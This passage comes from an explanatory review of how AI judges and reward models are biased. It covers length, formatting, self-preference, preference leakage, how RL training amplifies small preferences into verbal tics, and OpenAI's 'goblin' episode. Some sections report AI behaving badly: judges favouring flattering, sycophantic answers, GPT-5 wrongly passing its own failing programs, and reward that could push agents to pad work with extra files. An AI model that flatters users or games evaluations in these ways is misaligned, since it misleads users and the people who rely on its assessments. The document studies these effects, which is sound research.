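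This evidence is indirect, although retraining the reward models on counterexamples made them choose the altered answers less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues also treat the training labels as human choices, but the Skywork collection includes a dataset, OffsetBias, whose losing answers were deliberately flawed. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from how researchers constructed the pairs.

A much larger experiment suggests why exaggeration happens. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes as labels. In pairs held out for testing, readers tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. The reward models' choices followed both features more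 closely than the readers' choices did.

Very early in training, a reward model picked the readers' choice in 82% of pairs where readers had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, its accuracy on the shorter answers slowly rose, while its accuracy on the longer ones stayed roughly level. Length is easy to detect, and readers usually preferred the longer answer, so a model can reduce its loss quickly by relying on length. Learning what made the shorter answers better takes many more examples. The dependence on length and markdown fell with more data and larger models, but remained higher than in the human labels.

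### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the formatting of preferred and rejected answers in several existing datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and vote, bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. In a dataset that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually favors formatting more strongly than people do, and that it favors emojis and links while people do not.

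The datasets contain different answers, so these gaps reflect how often the answers used formatting as well as what the judges preferred. The evidence on emojis is also limited. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of the answers people preferred and 0.62% of those people rejected, compared with 1.99% and 1.40% for GPT-4. GPT-4's preference for bold text was much smaller in another dataset, where it scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Those criteria may have reduced the influence of formatting on its scores.

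In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the content the same. They took answers containing a particular kind of formatting, removed it, and asked judges to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, emojis 86.75% and lists 75.75%. FsfairX, a reward model trained on a mixture of datasets, chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15%. ArmoRM, a reward model that explicitly considers several qualities, chose bold text 98% of the time and lists and emojis about half the time. People did not judge these pairs, so the results show that the AI judges had strong formatting preferences, but not how much those preferences differ from readers'.

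Reward models can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, the figure rose to 77.5%, though these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data.

### People and models judging the same answers

The fairest comparison uses datasets in which people and models have labelled the same pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed one such dataset, MultiPref, which contains about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. The researchers then calculated how far each group's choices agreed with those records beyond chance, and scaled the result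 by how often the trait distinguished the answers. A score of 1 would mean the group always chose the answer with more of the trait, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
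| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups rewarded the same traits, and the AI judge did so most strongly, but the differences are modest. On verbosity, non-experts were closer to GPT-4 Turbo than to the experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge follows simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts follow simpler ones than experts do.

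The measured relationships may also be weaker in the human labels because each column combines many people who disagree with one another, while GPT-4 Turbo is a single judge with one set of preferences. The scores cannot distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent ones, and neither could a reward model trained on the labels.

Using separate datasets, Wang and colleagues also found a difference between experts and other raters. They scored their reward models with and without an adjustment for length and formatting. The adjustment hardly changed the results on expert labels, but it changed them considerably on crowd votes from Chatbot Arena and on labels from GPT-4. Human judging may therefore reduce the influence of style more when it is done carefully.

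Newer judges still differ from people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people's on 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out questions with one correct answer. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time. All three favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. The models also preferred, more strongly than people did, answers that discussed a situation in terms of emotions and empathy instead of personal growth and resilience.

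On posts from an academic advice forum on Reddit, GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal answers, while users tended to prefer concise, informal ones. Its choices matched users' about 30% of the time on this forum and a legal advice forum, below the 50% expected from random choice. Reddit votes probably reflect more than the quality of the writing, so they are weaker evidence of taste than labels from people who compared two answers directly.

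Prompted judges and reward models can also rate the same answers differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that two prompted judges, from the Gemma and Qwen families, strongly preferred longer answers to research questions, while a trained Skywork reward model hardly did. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found a clear length bias in reward models trained on Skywork data, but they tested answers that GPT-4o had deliberately lengthened. A judge's preference for length therefore depends partly on what the extra text contains.

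### Fiction

Stories cannot be judged against a correct answer. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and others vote on them. They paired stories written for the same prompt only if the one with clearly more votes had been posted later, so that a longer time online could not explain its lead. The winning story was longer in 65% of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length favoured neither side.

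On the 2,480 test pairs, the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, and smaller open models agreed 56–60% of the time. Reward models trained on earlier votes from the same forum reached 78%, and the best of them had only 8 billion parameters. Teaching a trained judge to reason before judging lowered its agreement to 72%, although reasoning often helps in mathematics and programming.

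The trained models may partly have learned this forum's tastes, such as a liking for twists and surprising humour. Fein and colleagues had one of them rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked people to choose between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt. People chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. Training on human votes made a model agree more with people about human-written stories, but helped much less with stories written by models.

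### Where AI judges are less biased

AI judges can put more weight on severe errors than people do. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 32 models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on, and estimated how much each of 29 properties affected the choice. With other properties equal, an answer with fewer severe errors than the other had a 62.9% chance of winning with people and a 76.2% chance with GPT-4 Turbo. However, GPT-4 Turbo had also identified the errors for the study. It was unlikely to penalise an error it had missed, so the comparison probably favours it somewhat, although the researchers checked its error annotations and agreed with 85.1% of them.

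When users had expressed an opinion, they most rewarded answers that supported it. The three properties GPT-4 Turbo rewarded most were an absence of severe errors, clarity and rich information. People also disliked answers that admitted a model's limits, although GPT-4 Turbo did too for some kinds of request, including creative writing.

The finding about opinions seems to conflict with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose prompted judges chose flattering answers far more often than people did. The two studies used different models as judges, but their human raters also differed. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, so replies that agreed were agreeing with the voter, whereas the raters in the Bharadwaj study read replies to opinions that a model had written. People may resist flattery better when it is aimed at someone else. If so, hired raters would be a poor guide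 to what pleases users.

AI judges can also give presentation less weight than people do. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three AI judges compared reports by data-analysis agents. The AI judges put less weight on visual clarity than people did and more on statistical justification. They also chose the agent that had produced more files 71.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for people. More files may mean a more thorough analysis, but they are also easy to produce, so a judge that favors them could encourage agents to pad their work with extra files.

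## Whether AI judges favour writing like their own

A liking for length, lists or warmth would push every model trained on AI verdicts in much the same direction. For AI feedback to give each model family its own style, a judge has to favour text that resembles what it would write itself. The usual argument that judges do this has three steps:

1. A judge prefers text that it finds easy to predict.
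2. The text it can predict most easily is text like its own.
3. A model trained on the judge's verdicts therefore drifts towards the judge's style.

Models predict writing from their own family more easily than other writing. Researchers disagree about whether AI judges favour writing because it is easier for them to predict, and few experiments have tested whether training on their feedback shifts a model's style toward the judge's.

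### The surprise score

Researchers can check how well a language model predicts a text that already exists. The surprise score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

surprise score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the reading model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the surprise score, is 1.15. If the last token had a probability of 0.4 instead, the score would fall to 0.80. A lower score means a more predictable text. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the surprise score, or 3.16 and 2.24 here.

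The score depends on which model computes it and what context that model is given. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, describe a model that answered a request for a story with the single word "Silence". This answer scored 6.2 per token because the scoring model was not given the request. They therefore placed the writing prompt before every story and averaged over the story's tokens only.

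### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries to judge, one written by the judge itself and the other by another model or a person. Each judge tended to favour its own. When two impartial models compare their summaries, their confidence in their own should add up to 100%, so if one prefers its own with 60% confidence, the other should prefer its own with 40%. For every pair of models, the total was more than 100%.

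Judges may prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. In one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the researchers swapped the labels showing each summary's source. The labels made no clear difference in the other collection or for Llama 2.

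Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the preferences of eight AI judges with those of Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other answer. This gap was the largest of the eight, and three of the judges slightly undervalued their own answers. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 just gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

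This measure probably overstates the bias. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and individual votes are noisy. When one model is usually better, a vote against it is more likely than a vote for it to be a mistake. Even an impartial judge would therefore disagree more often with the votes against GPT-4.

Later work confirms that quality and uncertainty explain much of the apparent self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often favour their own answers because those answers are better, although they also favour some of their own wrong ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examined hard questions, where a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it is guessing. In reproductions of four well-known papers, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

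AI judges can favour their own output even when there is an objective standard. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests and compared their answers with the actual results. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by models from other families. Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, which explains part of this gap. But GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as lenient towards its own programs even on tests that both it and one of three other strong models had failed.

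GPT-5's bias was much smaller on medical answers, at 1.54 times the rate for unrelated models, and Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than others'. On another set of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight of its judges ranked their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did. The size of the bias depended on the measure. Claude Opus ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did but gave them almost no extra points.

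### Familiarity as an explanation

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that AI judges favour their own answers because they prefer predictable text. They calculated each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared the judge's choices with people's. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of them, this preference was about equally strong whether or not the pair included one of their own answers. Every judge's own answers were also more predictable to it, on average, than those of other models.

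Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the probabilities needed for this calculation are not available for OpenAI's models. The comparison also did not control for answer length.

A study of fiction points the same way. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five AI models. Human readers rated the two groups about equally, averaging 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5 for creativity. An AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including creativity, fluency and surprise. It also gave higher scores to stories that were more predictable to the same model. However, the judge gave every AI story full marks on several qualities, and people also rated more predictable stories slightly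 higher. Some unpredictable stories may be harder to follow.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference disappears among equally familiar texts. They examined nine open-weight judges, using the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. Within that quarter, judges wrongly passed their own programs 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for a test of following instructions. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain all of the bias in programming, although a judge's own programs may have been the most predictable within the quarter. Recognition made a larger difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it failed to identify.

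Another approach is to remove the models' own prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-written sentences. A program could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made them. They showed almost no self-preference (0.003 points on a seven-point scale) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

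This is expected if self-preference works through wording, since every model chose from the same sentences. It also fits the view that most measured self-preference is an artefact. However, judges rated the same selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's. Judges in ordinary preference training see no such labels.

### Preference leakage

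In most forms of RLAIF, the judge reads answers from the model being trained rather than its own answers, so the relevant bias is towards related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges' bias towards models trained on data from the judge or a related model. They distinguished three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both may belong to the same family.

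In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a base model (the students), each on the answers from one of these models (its teacher). The students then answered questions from two standard tests, and the teachers judged the students' answers against one another.

The leakage score compares two teachers' verdicts on their two students. Each student has a win rate from its own teacher and another from the other teacher. The researchers calculate how far the first is above the average of the two, as a percentage of that average, and the leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to student B's teacher. The average is 50%, so the win rate from A's own teacher is 20% above average. If there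 are no ties, the same is true of B, and the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger Qwen model. All the large scores involve Gemini. Because the score combines two judges, we can't tell from it whether both favoured their students or only one did.

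Li and colleagues varied the relationship for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, and the bias became weaker as the relationship became more distant.

| Judge and source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

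These students had learned by imitation. To test learning from AI feedback, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on human-written answers. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of answers and trained one student on each judge's choices using DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. A judge's preferences can therefore pass to a student through the judge's choices alone, but in this experiment the effect was less than a quarter as large as when students copied the judge's answers. The experiment used a single round of DPO on a small model, so longer training might have a larger effect.

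Style accounted for part of the bias. In a repeat of the GPT and Gemini comparison with a newer Gemini judge, the bias score was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, to 9.8% after their formatting was removed, and to 11.2% after their wording was changed. The judges favoured their students' answers even though they were no better than chance at recognising them. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time.

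### Which models' styles earn higher rewards

A reward model outputs only a score, so it has no prose of its own to compare with the answers it prefers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether reward models favour text that a particular language model can predict unusually well. The study used 4,800 answers by 24 models to 2,400 prompts. It measured the average log-probability that each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families assigned to each answer, calculated per byte because the models divide text into tokens differently.

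Some answers are easy for every model to predict, so Fein and colleagues took each answer's score under one language model and subtracted its median score under the other nine. For example, an answer that scores −0.50 under one Qwen model and has a median of −0.60 under the others gets a relative score of +0.10. They then calculated the rank correlation between each language model's relative scores and the rewards from five reward models. A positive correlation means that answers more typical of that language model tend to earn higher rewards. The table shows four of the ten language models.

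| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

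The correlations averaged only about 0.1 across all ten language models, ignoring the sign. The strongest, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. All three families showed correlations, but some were negative, so a reward model may reward or penalise a family's style.

All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, including the two built on Llama, so a simple preference for their own family does not explain the pattern. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3 8B itself. Fein and colleagues suspect the preference data is the cause, since all three families are heavily represented in it. If they are right, a reward model could spread the style of whichever models were common in its training data, even those from other families.

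The test did not control for quality, so answers typical of Qwen2.5 may also have been better. It also pooled answers to different prompts, while preference training compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues could not test the styles of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because they had no access to those models' token probabilities.

### Following writers and judges through training

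The most direct test of the familiarity argument found little support for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open model families through training, examining each stage as both a writer and a judge. OLMo-2 has a base model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final model trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr starts from the Mistral 7B base model and has an SFT and a DPO stage. If training makes writers more predictable and also makes judges favour predictable text more strongly, the judges would reward the narrowing of the writers' style.

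Each of the seven models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". The researchers measured the stories' predictability in two ways. The first was an outside measure, the surprise score under the other family's base model. The second was the surprise score under the family's own final model minus the score under its own base model. A negative difference means that training had made that kind of story more predictable to the family's model.

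| Stage | Surprise to the outside model | Change in the family's own view | Judge's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | −7.7% | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.243 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | −0.139 | +0.023 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | −0.325 | +0.076 |

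Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising to the outside model than the base model's stories, and those from the trained Zephyr models were 24 to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this change came with SFT. DPO did not make the stories more predictable to the outside model, but each family's final model predicted the DPO stories better than the SFT stories.

Some of this familiarity came from a general assistant style that was also familiar to the other family's trained model. After Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted the other family's scores, 0.692 of the 1.015 difference between stages remained for OLMo-2, and 0.261 of 0.569 for Zephyr. About two-thirds of the drift in OLMo-2 and a little under half in Zephyr was therefore specific to the family. These figures are somewhat inflated because the base and final models scored their own stories, which models generally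 predict more easily. The OLMo-2 SFT and DPO stories avoid this problem, and they also became more familiar from one stage to the next.

The judges changed much less. Each one compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family, reading every pair in both orders. The researchers then estimated how its choices depended on predictability:

probability of choosing x = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (log length of x − log length of y)

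The slope b is negative if the judge prefers the more predictable story. For OLMo-2, the slope went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final model. The two stories in a pair differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, so the judge's preference for the more predictable story grew from about 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points. Zephyr's slope moved in the opposite direction.

With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a small change. At 95% confidence, training increased the preference for predictable stories by at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. A preference of this size could still matter over a long training run, and the data do not rule out a doubling of OLMo-2's initial preference.

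Training did change the judges in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but only the two base models passed when asked which was "more creative". All the trained models failed that version, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The main results therefore use the word "better".

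The study has several limits besides using only ten prompts. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the stories ran to at most 220 tokens, some ending mid-sentence. No judge read stories by its own family, so the experiment tested whether judges prefer predictable writing in general. The surprise scores used to estimate the slopes came from base models, so they do not show how a trained judge responds to text that training has made familiar to it.

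The two stories in each pair also came from different stages of training. Those from the later stage were usually more predictable, so a judge that favoured them for another reason would have appeared to prefer predictability. When the researchers adjusted for stage, the slopes of the trained OLMo-2 judges moved close to zero or became slightly positive.

The two researchers tried to solve this problem by producing pairs from Zephyr's final model alone. Asking it for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did, but the stories contradicted themselves. Choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories also yielded some broken ones. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They did not run the AI judges on these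 pairs, because a judge that made the same choices might have been choosing the better stories.

### The missing experiments

A fair test of whether AI judges favour predictable text needs pairs of stories that human readers find equally good but that differ in predictability. Stronger models, or people, could write less predictable stories that still make sense. The judges should include large current models, reading work from their own model family and from others, and each judge's own token probabilities should be used to measure predictability. Developers of closed models could run this test most easily because they can see those probabilities.

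Testing whether students drift towards a judge's style requires a training experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only who labels them: one AI judge, a judge from another family, or people. They could then measure whether each student's writing had become more predictable to its own judge than to the other. The students would need several rounds of training, because a preference too weak to notice in a single comparison may have a larger effect when training rewards it repeatedly. The DPO experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it measured the judges' verdicts on the students rather than the students' prose, and it had no group trained on human labels.

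## How a slight preference becomes a habit

If a judge chooses answers containing a certain phrase 55% of the time, someone reading its verdicts would hardly notice the preference. Training on those verdicts can still make a rare phrase common, because reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher instead of reproducing the 55% rate. The push continues until the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the gain.

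### From a reward to a probability

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) the starting model's probability. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

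ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

or, without the logarithms,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal trained model is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by an exponential of that answer's reward. The formula uses ∝, which means "proportional to", because these products still have to be divided by their total. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results from control theory and earlier reinforcement learning.

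Now divide the possible answers into those with a tic and those without. Suppose rewards are distributed in the same way in both groups, except that answers with the tic score δ higher. Each of them then gains an extra factor of exp(δ/β), so

odds of the tic after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a tic that appears in a fraction p of answers.

Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of answers, β is 0.1, and the reward difference δ is 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(δ/β), which is exp(2), or about 7.39. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.151, so the phrase now appears in about 13% of answers. If developers use this model as the next starting point and train it with the same reward, the odds rise by the same factor again, to 1.11, and the phrase appears in about 53%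 of answers. A third round would take it to 89%.

The first round stops at 13% because of the penalty. Going from 2% to 13% raises the average reward by 0.022 and adds a penalty of 0.014. Using the phrase in every answer would raise the average reward by 0.196, but the penalty would be 0.39. In the second round, the penalty counts only the movement away from 13%, so it no longer includes the earlier change. Two rounds with β at 0.1 have the same result as one round with β at 0.05. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) states that repeatedly updating the reference model can also make the reward's effect accumulate in diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

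The table applies the formula to other strengths of preference, again starting from 2% with β at 0.1.

| Labels favouring the phrase | Reward advantage δ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 13% | 53% |
| 58% | 0.32 | 33% | 92% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 50% row matches the earlier example of evenly split raters, the 58% row matches the panel where seven of ten like the phrase, and the 70% row matches the single AI judge. With the AI judge, the phrase becomes almost universal.

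In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. The ideal trained model shows the trait more often than the starting model exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers with the trait than among those without it. A phrase that merely accompanies better answers can meet this condition. When β is small, a few very high-scoring answers with the trait can be enough, even if answers with the trait score lower on average. The trait's frequency doesn't change if the starting model always or never shows it.

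Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest. They selected among finished answers rather than training a model, and they measured agreement rather than style, but the change was in the predicted direction.

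### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that a model can change the probability of each answer independently. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, which would leave the tic rarer than predicted. Training also adjusts parameters that affect many answers at once. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards for valid answers, argues that when β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution, training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers. In that case, the model could lose more variety than the formula suggests.

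Even a model that reached the optimum could have little variety. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm is used. One reason is that, under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probability. If one wording was 50 times as probable as an equally rewarded alternative, it stays 50 times as probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few answers to maximising average reward; the penalty only opposes that pressure.

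The worked example also keeps δ constant. In practice, a judge may reward a phrase less when it appears three times in an answer, or a developer may train a new reward model between rounds. Other parts of the reward may also discourage the phrase. The 53% therefore illustrates how rewards compound but does not predict the result for any particular model.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a tic of this sort spread through a commercial assistant. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked the company to include both words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially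 alarming at the time.

The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. When OpenAI looked again, it found the word concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

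OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have affected the personality settings more evenly. The concentration of creature metaphors in the Nerdy setting points to something about that personality, but not necessarily to its training. The setting's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". These instructions could encourage creature metaphors without any special reward, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy more often.

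With the help of Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Since the answers compared were to the same task, the higher scores can't be explained by some tasks both inviting goblins and earning high scores. The words themselves may not have earned the extra reward, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, but the amplification formula predicts that the words will become more common in either case. Predicting the size of the increase would also require the reward difference and the strength of the penalty, which OpenAI didn't publish.

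The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, a doubling from 10% to 20% of answers with the prompt would match a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. This is roughly what would happen if training multiplied the odds of the word by the same factor everywhere. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The matching rises support this, but another reward that favoured creatures in every setting could also have produced them. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have helped show which explanation was right, but OpenAI does not report one.

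OpenAI also describes a loop that could carry a tic further:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns the word again, this time by imitation.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The reused answers are a plausible cause, though rewards in GPT-5.5's own training may also have contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the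 reward as the source, and the company doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of any rewards in the new model's training.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop shows how much the setting had contributed, but it is little evidence about training, because the model no longer received the prompt that most encouraged the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It suppressed the word without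 removing the learned tendency, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the goblin references.

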